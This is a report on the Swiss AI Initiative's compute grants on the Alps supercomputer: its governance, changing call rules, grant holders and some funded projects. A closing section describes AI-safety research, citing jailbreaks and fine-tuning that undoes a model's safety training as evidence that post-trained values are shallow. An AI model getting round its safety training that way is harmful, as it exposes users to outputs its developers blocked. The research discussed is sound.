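# The Swiss AI Initiative's compute grants: how projects are chosen, what they study and who takes part

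## The initiative, its supercomputer and the institutions taking part

The Swiss AI Initiative is a research programme that builds open, large-scale artificial intelligence (AI) models on Alps, the supercomputer of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, started it in December 2023. It is best known for the language model Apertus. Researchers in Switzerland and abroad can also apply to it for grants, which consist mostly of computing time on Alps, for their own projects in fields from medicine to robotics.

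Most of this work concerns foundation models, large models that are trained on broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks. Training one can take months on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Few universities have that many. At the launch, Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, argued that science should take the lead in the field "rather than leaving it to a few multinational corporations", according to EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*.

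### Who pays and who decides

The initiative began with more than 10 million GPU hours contributed by CSCS, which belongs to ETH Zurich. A GPU hour is one graphics processor used for one hour. According to EPFL, the plan was to use ten million of these hours within 12 months, which would take a single processor over 1,100 years of continuous running.

Funding followed in October 2024, when ETH Zurich and EPFL founded the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI) to run the initiative. The ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* gives the amount as CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028. The two schools and outside donors also contribute, but the Board did not say how much. The Board supervises the ETH Domain, a group of federal institutions comprising ETH Zurich, EPFL and four research institutes: PSI, WSL, Empa and Eawag.

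Later descriptions make this history slightly unclear. In September 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative's home page presented the hours and the CHF 20 million together, as if both dated from the start. An August 2026 copy of EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* mentions 20 million twice in quick succession, which a reader could take for two separate grants, although the ETH Board announced only one.

ETH Zurich and EPFL share control equally. SNAI's supervisory, management and research bodies draw the same number of people from each school, and its first executive co-directors were the heads of the two schools' AI centres, Alexander Ilic and Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche. A steering committee on which the two schools have equal voting power sets the scientific direction. Two professors from each school sat on it in the first phase. By July 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative listed three from each: Ana Klimovic,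 Andreas Krause and Siddhartha Mishra for ETH Zurich, and Antoine Bosselut, Pascal Frossard and Martin Jaggi for EPFL. CSCS, which supplies the supercomputer, has an observer on the committee but no vote. The other universities and hospitals taking part have no vote either.

Five of those six voting members, all but Klimovic, also appear on the initiative's April 2026 list of grant holders. Committee members therefore have a stake in how the hours are divided, which is hard to avoid in a small country where the people competent to steer such a programme also want to use it.

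### What a GPU hour buys

Alps is large by academic standards. Its main partition has 10,752 GH200 chips in 2,688 nodes of four (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*). Each GH200, made by the American company NVIDIA, combines a conventional processor with a GPU, so one chip running for one hour is one GPU hour. CSCS engineers use software to divide the machine into separate platforms, including those for weather and climate, traditional scientific simulation, and machine learning. They built the machine learning platform for the Swiss AI Initiative. They can move nodes between platforms, and did so to speed up the training of Apertus.

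The Swiss AI Initiative offers large grants for projects that need more than 500,000 GPU hours and small grants of up to 32,000, according to a November 2026 copy of its page *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration*. The page gives a total of 10 to 20 million GPU hours for 2026, the same range EPFL gave for 2025. For comparison, 10,000 GPUs running all year, or 8,760 hours, yield 87.6 million GPU hours.

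| GPU hours | What the figure stands for | Calculation | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | Ceiling of a small grant | 32,000 ÷ 4,380 | About 7 processors for six months |
| 500,000 | Threshold for a large grant | 500,000 ÷ 8,760 | About 57 processors for a year |
| 10 million | Lower end of the 2026 total | 10 ÷ 87.6 | About 11% of a year of 10,000 processors |
| 20 million | Upper end of the 2026 total | 20 ÷ 87.6 | About 23% of a year of 10,000 processors |

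With the exact chip count, the last two shares fall slightly, to about 11% and 21%. Either way, the initiative plans to allocate between a tenth and a quarter of the machine's yearly capacity, enough for 20 to 40 projects of 500,000 hours each.

Apertus is an example of what such amounts can do. It is a fully open language model, so its weights, training data and code are all public. Its makers released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Version 1.5, which CSCS (2026) announced in July 2026, also takes in images and audio. People downloaded Apertus more than four million times within a year of its first release, but in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, Ibrahim (2026) judged that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness.

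The main training run of the 70-billion-parameter version used about 6 million GPU hours, according to Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*. Their other measurements give a similar figure of 5.8 million, based on 15 trillion training tokens (words or pieces of words) and a speed of 723 tokens a second per GPU on 4,096 GPUs. The actual total was higher because the 6 million excludes failures, downtime and early performance problems. The team estimates that repeating the run on a working set-up would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU hours, including overheads.

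The run therefore used as much compute as twelve large grants at the 500,000-hour threshold, or nearly 190 small grants at their 32,000-hour ceiling. A grant of 500,000 hours is too small to train another Apertus 70B, but it could support a smaller model. The compute needed for training rises roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of data, so 500,000 hours should be enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on some 11 trillion tokens, if it ran as efficiently as the large one. For 32,000 hours, the same calculation gives about 0.7 trillion tokens, which suggests that small grants are better suited to adapting existing models or training much smaller ones.

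It is less clear which hours Apertus used. EPFL's *Apertus* attributes both the language model and the initiative's other foundation models to the CSCS investment of "over 10 million GPU hours". But Coles and colleagues date the start of the training campaign to early 2025, more than a year after the launch and outside the 12 months in which the initiative had planned to use its first allotment. Either that allotment lasted longer than planned or CSCS added to it, and EPFL does mention "further compute commitments". No public breakdown of the hours has turned up.

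### The first phase: appointed leads

Before the open calls, in a first phase that ran until September 2024, the Swiss AI Initiative's steering committee appointed 30 scientific leads to a set of research areas. Each lead shared responsibility for progress in their area with the research groups that joined. Some areas, called "verticals", were fields of application, and the aim in each was to build a foundation model for that domain. Others, called "horizontals", covered problems that large models have in every domain, such as security and efficient training.

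| Type | Area | Scientific leads |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Sciences | Brbic, Schwaller, Marinkovic |
| Vertical | Health | Rätsch, Salathé, Fellay |
| Vertical | Education | Käser, Sachan |
| Vertical | Sustainability and climate | Mishra, Schemm, Hoefler, Salzmann |
| Vertical | Ego-centric (first-person) vision and robotics | Alahi, Pollefeys, Katzschmann |
| Horizontal | Fundamentals of foundation models | Yang, He, Zdeborova, Flammarion |
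| Horizontal | Human-AI alignment | Ash, Gulcehre |
| Horizontal | Security, red teaming (testing by simulated attack) and privacy of language models | Troncoso, Tramèr |
| Horizontal | Large-scale multimodal models | Cotterell, Zamir |
| Horizontal | Tools and infrastructure for scaling | Klimovic, Falsafi |
| Horizontal | Advanced large language models | Bosselut, Jaggi, Schlag |

The initiative said it had five horizontals but listed six, and EPFL was still writing "five" in August 2026. The sixth, advanced language models, is the most closely tied to Apertus because its three leads, Bosselut, Jaggi and Imanol Schlag, also lead the Apertus project. It may have been added later to an original five, but that is a guess.

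Open competition began with the Swiss AI Initiative's *Call for Large Grants* in spring 2025. The requested fields included language models, multimodality, safety, education, science, health, climate and robotics, which all have a counterpart in the table above, plus a new one on AI and democratic processes. Going by surnames, 21 of the 30 first-phase leads were on the list of grant holders in April 2026.

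### Three counts of who takes part

In September 2026 the home page gave the initiative's size as "over 800 researchers" from more than ten Swiss academic institutions, the same figure that ZHAW's *CAI contributes to Swiss Open LLM release* had used in 2025. The initiative counts 70 professors who specialise in AI among the 800. That number has hardly changed either, since EPFL reported over 75 professors at the launch and the ETH Board wrote of over 70 when SNAI began. Both figures are round numbers given without a list of names, and they describe the expertise the initiative can draw on rather than the number of people using Alps.

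The third count uses the Swiss AI Initiative's *Swiss AI Members*, which lists the researchers who hold a large or small grant. The initiative calls them members and asks them to help review small proposals. The April 2026 copy has 117 names, which are grouped here by the affiliation printed beside each one.

| Affiliation | Names, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| EPFL | 36 |
| ETH Zurich | 30 |
| Swiss Data Science Center (SDSC) | 2 |
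| Cantonal universities: Zurich 8, Basel 2, Geneva 2, Bern 1, Lausanne 1, Svizzera italiana 1 | 15 |
| University hospitals: Zurich 4, Lausanne 2, Basel 1, Geneva 1 | 8 |
| Universities of applied sciences: HES-SO 2, SUPSI (through IDSIA) 2, Lucerne 1 | 5 |
| MeteoSwiss, the federal weather office | 1 |
| Companies: LatticeFlow AI | 1 |
| Institutions abroad | 19 |
| **Total** | **117** |

ETH Zurich and EPFL together account for 66 names, or 56%. The counts in the other rows are approximate because some people have two employers. Two of the researchers counted under cantonal universities also list a hospital affiliation, and counting them under hospitals instead would leave 13 for the universities and 10 for the hospitals.

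The list names people who hold or have held a grant. It doesn't include the size of each grant, its dates or the hours used, and a researcher with three grants appears once. The 117 names are therefore not a count of projects, and EPFL's 36 names, 31% of the list, don't show its share of the hours.

Being absent from the April list of members shows even less than being on it. A June 2026 copy of the Swiss AI Initiative's *All Projects* names academic leads for each funded project, and 11 of them are missing from the April list. Two are Gerd Kortemeyer of ETH Zurich and Patrick Jermann of EPFL, who share an education project with two people who are listed. The two months between the copies probably do not explain the gap, since all the other leads of each affected project were already listed. Klimovic, who has a vote on the steering committee, is not on the list. A December 2026 search found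 no later version, so these figures also leave out anyone who joined through a more recent call.

### Beyond the two federal schools

The institutions taking part have changed since the Swiss AI Initiative began. For the first phase, it named ten institutions where its professors worked: ETH Zurich, EPFL, CSCS, SDSC, the University of Zurich and its hospital, the research institutes Idiap and IDSIA, and the universities of applied sciences HES-SO and ZHAW. By April 2026, the member list included nobody from CSCS, Idiap or ZHAW, but it had added people from the universities of Basel, Bern, Geneva and Lausanne and from three more university hospitals. It has no one from the four research institutes of the ETH Domain, although their permanent staff are eligible to lead large projects, like professors at ETH Zurich and EPFL.

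Of the 19 members abroad, three are from the National University of Singapore and three from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open training data. Stanford, the University of Toronto and the German research centre Helmholtz-Zentrum Hereon have two each, and seven other institutions, including MIT and Cambridge, have one each. Members abroad outnumber those from the Swiss cantonal universities, although the programme presents itself in terms of national sovereignty. The rules for large grants require a lead in the ETH Domain, so foreign researchers join those projects as partners of a Swiss team.

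A separate body, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), deals with access for poorer countries. According to *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024), published by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), ICAIN is a project of the ministry, ETH Zurich, EPFL and international partners, and its first pilots, with Data Science Africa, concerned farming under climate change. The Swiss AI Initiative describes ICAIN as its link to the United Nations and to researchers in underserved regions.

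Few companies hold grants. The only one on the April 2026 list is LatticeFlow AI, through Petar Tsankov. GGBA's *Western Switzerland steps up support for AI driven innovation* reports a compute grant to another company, Neurosoft Bioelectronics, which may have been awarded after April. The telecommunications group Swisscom is not on the list of grant holders, but it became a member of SNAI in May 2025 (Swisscom, 2025), and the initiative calls it a strategic partner.

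### The universities of applied sciences

Switzerland's universities of applied sciences, which combine professional training with applied research, were part of the plan from the beginning. At the launch, Swissinfo named them among the dozen or so institutions whose expertise ETH Zurich and EPFL wanted to pool. Yet only five of the 117 names on the list are from these universities. The list doesn't show everything they do, however, and the four schools concerned have played quite different roles.

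HES-SO, in western Switzerland, has the most visible one. Its two members are Andrei Kucharavy and Pamela Delgado. Kucharavy is an academic lead of the Swiss language model project, alongside seven researchers from ETH Zurich and EPFL. The Apertus technical report lists three people from HES-SO Valais-Wallis as authors, including Kucharavy.

Lucerne has one member, Marc Pouly. A different Lucerne researcher, Andreas Marfurt, contributed to Apertus.

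SUPSI, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, takes part through IDSIA, an AI institute shared with the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI). Loris Roveda and Gianvito Grasso are on the list under IDSIA, and Grasso is also an academic lead on a project about molecules and living systems. Because USI is a cantonal university, a stricter count would credit the universities of applied sciences with only half of IDSIA. USI's *Apertus* (2025) names IDSIA as one of the creators of Apertus, on equal terms with the federal institutes and CSCS. That is hard to reconcile with the technical report, in which Hernández-Cano and colleagues list authors from HES-SO, Lucerne and ZHAW but none from IDSIA. Perhaps IDSIA's people contributed without being named as authors.

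The member list is most misleading about ZHAW, in Zurich. Mark Cieliebak, Alisa Rupenyan-Vasileva, Thilo Stadelmann and Kurt Stockinger of ZHAW joined at the launch, but in April 2026 the list included neither them nor anyone else from ZHAW. ZHAW's *Successful launch of the "Swiss AI Initiative"* gives their topics as health, vision and robotics, education and multimodal models. Stadelmann gave the example of robot training. Models usually learn a task from video filmed by an onlooker, and the partners wanted to add footage from the point of view of whoever performs it.

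But ZHAW continued to contribute. Its Centre for Artificial Intelligence says its involvement began in August 2023, before the public launch. Jan Deriu, a researcher there, helped collect Swiss training data for Apertus and check that it complied with privacy law, copyright and website owners' rules on automated collection. Deriu is an author of the technical report, and Cieliebak is named in its acknowledgements. The centre also wrote a paper with ETH Zurich on the inner workings of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. ZHAW says the initiative supported the paper.

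Someone at a university of applied sciences can work on the initiative's main product without holding a grant. Under the rules of the spring 2025 call, these schools had little reason to lead a large project. They could join a team, but at least one scientific lead had to come from the ETH Domain, and only ETH Domain institutions could receive money for staff.

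## How large and small grants are awarded

The Swiss AI Initiative has opened four calls for large grants since February 2025, two a year, and accepts applications for small grants year-round. Outside experts review the large proposals, while researchers who already hold grants review the small ones. Over the four calls, the initiative has made more people eligible to lead a large project and reduced what a grant includes besides computing time.

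### A large proposal in spring 2025

The Swiss AI Initiative's most detailed public rules are for its first call, in spring 2025. Researchers had 31 days from 28 February to apply. By 24 March they had to submit a declaration of intent with a provisional title, keywords and a preliminary list of team members, including the scientific leads responsible for the project's results and reports. Teams still looking for partners could say so in the declaration.

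The full proposal was due a week later, on 31 March. Its main part was a research plan of at most five pages, excluding references and an appendix. Applicants had to describe the state of research in their field, what they wanted to achieve, what was new about it and why it mattered to Switzerland and beyond. They also had to cover data availability, ethical questions, and how they would distribute and license their results.

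Applicants for large grants had to run their method at a smaller scale on GH200 chips on Alps first. They reported the results in the appendix, along with the software they planned to use and a justification of the hours. Test runs are useful because training code that is fast on a few processors can be much less efficient on thousands, which have to keep exchanging data. The requirement also favours groups that already have access to Alps, since a newcomer would first need a small grant or some other allocation from CSCS.

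International experts then reviewed the proposals, and a panel organised by SNAI assessed them. Four of the six selection criteria came with a note on what would count as evidence.

| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Scientific excellence | The judgement of the international external reviewers |
| Strength and complementarity of the team | Earlier collaboration, a range of expertise, work across institutions or disciplines |
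| Expected impact | The value of the open models, data, evaluations or platforms to come, plus plans for technology transfer and outreach |
| Feasibility within one year | Preliminary results, experience of managing large AI projects, progress in collecting data, plans for complying with the law |
| Fit with the scope of the call | None specified |
| Fit with the goals of the initiative | None specified |

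The external reviewers matter because most voting members of the programme's steering committee hold grants themselves. Their reviews are only a partial safeguard, however, since the initiative did not say who would sit on the SNAI panel or how much weight the panel would give them. Some of the evidence also favours established groups, since a new professor with a good idea may have no earlier collaborations to cite and no experience of running a large AI project.

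The call document lists two dates for the decision, 30 April and 7 May, and projects could start on 8 May. Even the later date left little more than five weeks between the deadline and the decision, which is quick for international peer review.

Accepted projects were not guaranteed all the hours they had requested. The initiative warned that the amount would depend on the total requested by all accepted projects, so the panel could fund more projects by giving each one less. Teams had to use two thirds of their hours in the first six months. For a grant of 500,000 hours, that means keeping about 76 processors busy day and night for six months and about 38 for the next six. The initiative gave no reason, but such a rule stops projects from saving up their hours and all needing the machine at the same time near the end. It is hard on teams that still have to hire people or collect data. EPFL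 did not repeat the rule in its announcements of the later calls.

Each team had to acknowledge CSCS and the initiative for the resources it received, and submit a report to the initiative at the end of the year. The initiative could also ask teams to explain who would own the results and whether the results would be open source, and to document the model and its training data. Teams would prepare this documentation with the AI centres of the two schools, for use in any later lawsuit or official request about copyright, personal data or AI regulation.

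### How the rules changed over four calls

The requested fields and the one-year duration stayed the same from spring 2025 to autumn 2026. The table compares the rest, using the initiative's spring 2025 document and EPFL's announcements of the later calls. For spring 2026, the decision date and the information on engineering help come from weaker sources, described below.

| | Spring 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
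|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 28 February | 11 August | No date found | 3 August |
| Declaration of intent | 24 March | 25 August | 16 March | 24 August |
| Full proposal | 31 March | 8 September | 31 March | 14 September |
| Decision | 30 April or 7 May | No date found | July | None found by early December |
| Who may lead | Permanent or tenure-track staff in the ETH Domain | As in spring 2025 | As in spring 2025 | Professors and senior researchers at any Swiss public academic or research institution |
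| Money for staff | Up to CHF 1 million per project, with 50% matching; about CHF 2 million in all | Up to CHF 1 million per project, research costs included; CHF 2 million in all | Up to CHF 200,000 in exceptional cases, research costs included | None listed |
| Engineering help | About 48 months of work, shared by all projects | 48 months, shared | Probably 48 months, shared | None listed |
| Reviewers | International experts, then a SNAI panel | No details in the announcement | No details in the announcement | External reviewers, plus two from CSCS |
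| GPU hours allocated | No figure found | No figure found | 8.5 million | No figure found |

According to EPFL's notice of the spring 2026 call, applicants still needed a permanent or tenure-track post in the ETH Domain. Researchers at cantonal universities and universities of applied sciences could first lead large projects in autumn 2026, when the required seniority was also lowered. EPFL's page on that call says that lead applicants need a doctorate and two years of research experience, and must be in a position to work independently, while co-applicants need only a doctorate.

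The new wording is narrower in that co-applicants, who may come from Switzerland or abroad, must work at a "public" academic or research institution. A strict reading would exclude Stanford, MIT and New York University, which are private. Four of the 117 grant holders on the April 2026 list were from these universities. EPFL may have meant only to exclude companies.

In spring 2025, a project could request up to CHF 1 million to pay doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, engineers or managers, but not its leads. Applicants had to contribute matching funds of 50%. The initiative did not say whether this meant 50% of the grant or of the total cost, so a team receiving the full CHF 1 million would have had to find either CHF 500,000 or another CHF 1 million. With about CHF 2 million available for 2025, two projects could have used the whole budget. That budget was still a large commitment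 for SNAI, equal to 40% of one year's share of the ETH Board's four-year grant. According to EPFL, the autumn 2025 call also had CHF 2 million, but it is unclear whether this was new money or the same annual sum.

By spring 2026 EPFL described allocating GPU hours as the "core purpose" of the programme and offered up to CHF 200,000 for staff and research costs only in exceptional cases. For autumn 2026 it listed only computing time. Most projects must now pay their staff from other sources, so large grants suit groups that already have this funding. This partly offsets the wider eligibility, because a researcher at a university of applied sciences may now lead a project but has to find the money for staff elsewhere.

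Engineering help is harder to trace. In 2025 the initiative offered projects about 48 months of its own engineers' time, equivalent to four people for a year. Applicants could ask for specialists in areas like data curation, scaling or evaluation, and did not have to match this help with money. The offer appears again, along with the CHF 200,000, in a June 2026 copy of the submission site run for the Swiss AI Initiative. That page is headed "3rd Call", the official name of the spring 2026 call, but gives the proposal deadline for the autumn call. Most likely someone updated the dates and left the spring text. If so, the spring 2026 projects could still get engineering help, but the autumn ones perhaps could not.

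CSCS gained a formal part in the selection. In autumn 2026, external reviewers judge four of the six original criteria: excellence, team, impact and feasibility within a year. Two CSCS reviewers separately check whether the project is ready to run, how efficiently its software uses the Alps supercomputer, and whether the timetable and requested hours are justified. Because CSCS operates Alps, its staff are well placed to spot inflated requests and slow code, which uses more hours than necessary. EPFL did not say whether a poor technical review is enough to reject a proposal.

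EPFL reported a total of 8.5 million GPU hours for the spring 2026 call, the only total published for any of the four calls. It did not give the number of projects, but 8.5 million hours would cover 17 projects of 500,000 hours each. The planned total for 2026 is 10 to 20 million hours, which leaves 1.5 to 11.5 million for the autumn call and the small grants.

No results of the autumn 2026 call had appeared by early December, and a copy of the Swiss AI Initiative's grants page from 23 November showed only the application dates. The results are not necessarily late. Proposals for the spring 2026 call were due on 31 March, and decisions were planned for July, according to FeedBagel's *Swiss AI Initiative Announces 3rd Large Project Call with 2026 Deadlines*, an aggregator's summary of the initiative's site. At the same pace, the autumn results would come between mid-December and mid-January.

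### Small grants and review by members

Applicants for small grants submit a two-page proposal through a Swiss AI Initiative site that runs on HotCRP, software for reviewing conference papers. Reviews take place every month, and a successful team has six months to use its hours. According to EPFL, the team needs at least one key participant from a Swiss academic institution. Small grants were therefore open to teams without anyone from the ETH Domain before large grants were.

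The Swiss AI Initiative has its own members review proposals and asks each of them to be available for up to one review a month. Members may decline, but repeated refusals or failures to reply "may be taken into consideration" when the initiative reviews their membership or judges their team's later proposals. The initiative has not said how many reviewers a proposal gets. With two per proposal, the 117 people on the April 2026 list could handle 58 proposals a month if each did one review.

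The main advantage is speed, since an idea in AI can go out of date within months and may lose much of its value while a researcher waits for a twice-yearly call. Members also know the field and often the machine, and they can read two pages quickly. A small grant is at most about a sixteenth of the threshold for a large one, so the stakes are modest too.

But members are judging people who compete with them for the same computing hours and often for the same results. A member could mark down a rival, support a friend or learn of an unpublished idea. Most members are at ETH Zurich or EPFL, which run the programme, so an applicant from a smaller institution is likely to face reviewers from those two schools, while an applicant from either school may know the reviewers personally. The pressure to accept reviews may also discourage members from stepping aside over a conflict of interest, because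 the initiative has not said publicly that such refusals don't count against them.

The initiative does not appear to have published any safeguards, such as a rule on declaring conflicts of interest, a ban on reviewing colleagues, an appeals process or a provision for outside members. HotCRP can keep reviewers away from proposals where they have declared a conflict, and the initiative may well use that function, but it does not mention it on its public pages. Publishing a conflict rule would take little effort and would not slow down the monthly reviews.

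### Requests between 32,000 and 500,000 hours

A team whose needs fall between the ceiling for small grants and the threshold for large ones can probably apply for a large grant. It might, for example, need 100,000 hours to adapt a mid-sized model to medical images. In both 2025 calls for large grants, the organisers stated that "smaller amounts are also possible", and in 2026 EPFL wrote that requests "can exceed" 500,000 hours, not that they must. The team would have to write a full proposal and wait for one of the two yearly deadlines. Splitting the work into several small grants would be awkward, because each lasts only six months and needs its own review.

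EPFL invited doctoral students from foreign universities to spend three to six months there in 2026 on projects that need a lot of compute. According to *Swiss AI Initiative Visiting PhD Programme 2026 at EPFL, Switzerland*, a job-board notice from ResearchersJob, they could afterwards apply for a continuation grant of up to 50,000 GPU hours. That is slightly above the ceiling for small grants. An EPFL professor or group leader had to nominate them, so this route is of little use to anyone without a contact there.

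CSCS runs a separate scheme called "Small Projects", which is easy to confuse with the initiative's small grants because both have the same limit. It offers up to 8,000 node-hours, according to the *Open Call* for the scheme from Swissnex, the Swiss government's network for science and innovation abroad. With four GPUs per node, that is 32,000 GPU hours.

| | Swiss AI Initiative small grant | CSCS Small Project |
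|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 32,000 GPU hours | 8,000 node-hours |
| Duration | Six months | Up to one year |
| Subject | AI, chiefly foundation models | Any scientific computing or code development |
| Who may apply | Teams with a participant from a Swiss academic institution | Researchers at Swiss academic institutions without a large CSCS allocation |
| Selection | Monthly review by grant holders | Technical assessment of feasibility |
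| Limit on applications | None found | One per researcher or group each year |

CSCS intends its scheme for people new to its machines and as a step towards its larger allocations. It does not rank the proposals by scientific merit, so applicants avoid being judged by their rivals. Either scheme would suit an AI researcher at a Swiss university who wants to run the tests that a large proposal requires.

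### Companies and the Neurosoft award

In spring 2025, companies could still be among the applicants for a large grant, but they could not receive money for staff. This may be why LatticeFlow AI is on the list of grant holders. From autumn 2025, EPFL allowed companies, public administrations and charities to join only as additional partners that neither request nor use any resources, and it repeated the rule in autumn 2026. Companies normally pay for time on CSCS machines, and in its slides CSCS directs the private sector to a commercial service called cscs2go.

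One reported award seems inconsistent with this. On 18 May 2026, GGBA, which promotes western Switzerland as a business location, wrote that the initiative had awarded Neurosoft Bioelectronics a "computational support grant" for Alps. The start-up makes soft electrodes that record brain activity, and it planned to train models that decode the signals. GGBA did not say which scheme the grant came from or how many hours it covered, and no other account found gives these details.

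Neurosoft's hours most likely came from a small grant. The spring 2026 large call can be ruled out if its decisions came in July as planned, and the autumn 2025 call did not allow companies to use the hours. Small grants are decided every month, but it is less clear whether a company may hold one. A Swissnex notice about the initiative's rolling call restricts eligibility to academic institutions and public research organisations, whereas EPFL requires only that someone in the team come from a Swiss academic institution. Neurosoft could have met EPFL's condition by applying with a university group, which might then formally hold the grant, or the initiative may have made an exception. Either way, the company would benefit from hours that other firms have to buy.

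### Missing figures and project IDs

A December 2026 search found no application numbers or acceptance rates for any call, and no list of hours per project, so it is impossible to tell whether a large grant is hard to win or whether proposals led from one school do better than those from the other. The closest thing to a count is the entry "10s of projects granted" in CSCS slides for the 2026 winter meeting of SKACH, the Swiss consortium for the SKA radio telescopes.

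CSCS's *Finance & Resources Extract 2025* breaks down the 7.6 million node-hours used in its User Lab, the programme for general scientific computing, by field and by institution, but gives no such breakdown for the Swiss AI Initiative. ETH Zurich and EPFL together used 49% of the User Lab's node-hours. IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, has published figures for individual projects. Its *Special Call results* lists the researcher, subject and allocation for each of nine projects that shared 115,007 node-hours on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland.

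Outsiders can trace projects through the acknowledgements in published papers, which the rules require. These usually name the Swiss AI Initiative and a CSCS grant "under project ID" followed by a code. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024) has the code a02, and *Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models* (2025), on weather forecasting, has a01. The critical care paper appeared in November 2024, before the first open call, so the codes cover projects from the initiative's first phase as well as later grants. A single paper can draw on several projects. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026), for example, lists both a139 and a145. CSCS has not said whether it assigns the numbers in order. If it does, it had opened at least 145 projects by October 2026.

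A search for grant codes will miss some papers because researchers don't all follow the standard wording. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) gives the code as just "40", presumably short for a40. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) thanks the initiative for a computational grant without giving a code.

A code also doesn't show how many computing hours a paper used. The weather forecasting team used Alps alongside Berzelius in Sweden and Gefion in Denmark, and the critical care researchers analysed their data on a secure ETH Zurich system for sensitive records. In such cases, the acknowledgement shows that a grant supported the work, but not which results came from Alps.

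## Projects on language models, AI safety and general methods

A June 2026 copy of the Swiss AI Initiative's project list has 17 projects. One is the Swiss language model project behind Apertus, and ten apply AI to a particular field, such as medicine or climate science. The other six deal with safety or with methods that could be useful in any field. "LLM" in their titles means large language model.

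| Project | Academic leads |
|---|---|
| COMPL-AI++: An Evaluation Framework for LLM Safety and Compliance | Vechev, Tramèr (ETH Zurich) |
| From Training a Model to Raising a Model (on student–teacher pretraining for safer AI) | West (EPFL); Anderson (Toronto); Aydin, Cyron (Hamburg University of Technology and Hereon); Kaczmarczyk (Technical University of Munich); Kosinski (Stanford); Raj (Northeastern) |
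| Democratizing LLMs for Global Languages with Mixtures of Multilingual Experts | Bosselut, Jaggi (EPFL); Schlag (ETH AI Center); Sennrich (Zurich); Low (National University of Singapore); Raffel (Toronto) |
| FlexLM: Efficient Targeted LLM Compression | Hoefler, Ashkboos (ETH Zurich); Chen (ETH Zurich and IST Austria); Jaggi, Garbaya (EPFL); Alistarh, Panferov (IST Austria) |
| Foundations of Multimodal Learning | Zamir, Zdeborova (EPFL); Tang, Krause (ETH Zurich); Fleuret (Geneva); Xie (New York University); Isola (MIT) |
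| Learning To Scale Next-Level Generative Models | Cevher, Gulcehre (EPFL); Hofmann (ETH Zurich); Favaro (Bern) |

The Swiss AI Initiative's "full list of funded projects" is incomplete. Of the 117 people on the initiative's April 2026 list of grant holders, 51 lead none of the 17 projects listed, probably because the project list omits small grants. It also predates the projects from the spring 2026 call, which were due to start in July, according to FeedBagel. The initiative's *4th Call for Large Projects* gives the total hours for those projects but no titles. The project list may be older than the June copy, since its footer has a 2025 copyright date. A December 2026 search found no newer version. The list has no abstracts, hours or publications, so a project's work has to be inferred from its title or from related papers.

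### COMPL-AI++: turning a law into tests

The same search found no paper on COMPL-AI++. Its name suggests an extension of COMPL-AI, a set of language-model tests that Vechev and others at ETH Zurich built with the company LatticeFlow AI and INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia. LatticeFlow's Petar Tsankov, a co-author of COMPL-AI, may be on the list of grant holders because of this project, although the project list does not name Tsankov as a lead.

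COMPL-AI is a response to the broad wording of the European Union's AI Act. For example, the Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness but doesn't give developers a target score. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) searched the Act for every requirement that could apply to a language model. They restated each one as a technical property that researchers already study, then chose or built a test for it where they could.

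Article 50(1), for instance, requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. Guldimann and colleagues test this with 74 yes/no questions, some straightforward and some deliberately misleading, to which a model should always answer that it is not human. The model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly.

Such a score is easy to compare across models, but it covers only part of the duty. A provider could use a notice in the chat window to inform people that they are talking to an AI, even if the model sometimes claims to be human. A perfect score also doesn't help users who never ask. Guldimann and colleagues tested models outside any finished product and state that the results have no legal force.

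Some requirements are harder to turn into tests. Article 13 requires that the people deploying a high-risk system can interpret its output. No method does this well for large models, so the team measured calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model can be well calibrated without anyone understanding how it reached an answer. The team found no adequate test for explainability or for how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results, so it left both unscored.

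The team tested 12 prominent models. The smaller models generally did poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all 12 struggled with fairness and diversity. The tests had weaknesses too. The team called many of the existing privacy tests simplistic, and the original COMPL-AI tested resistance to attack only with hand-written prompts. Resistance to attack would be an obvious area for COMPL-AI++ to improve, since Tramèr was a lead for security and red teaming in the initiative's first phase.

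### Raising a model

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant and teach it which requests to refuse. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that values added in post-training remain superficial. As evidence, they cited jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and cases where harmless further training accidentally undid the safety training. Four of the essay's five authors lead the Swiss project, which has nearly the same title.

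Their alternative is to rewrite the training text so that the model learns values and knowledge together from the first token. A single first-person narrator would experience everything in the text. Instead of the bare text of *Moby Dick*, the model would train on an account of the narrator sitting down to read the book. The narrator would talk to teachers, friends and relatives, and the material would progress from simple definitions of honesty to ethical dilemmas in medicine or law.

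No one could rewrite that much text by hand, so an existing model, the teacher, would produce everything the new model, the student, learns from. The teacher would have only the usual, fragile alignment, which Aydin and colleagues think is acceptable because nobody would be trying to jailbreak it while it worked. But the teacher's own mistakes and biases would still pass to the student, where they might be harder to remove. Aydin and colleagues also accept that developers would have to choose the values at the outset, that the resulting model would adapt less easily to other purposes, and that the method may not be enough by itself.

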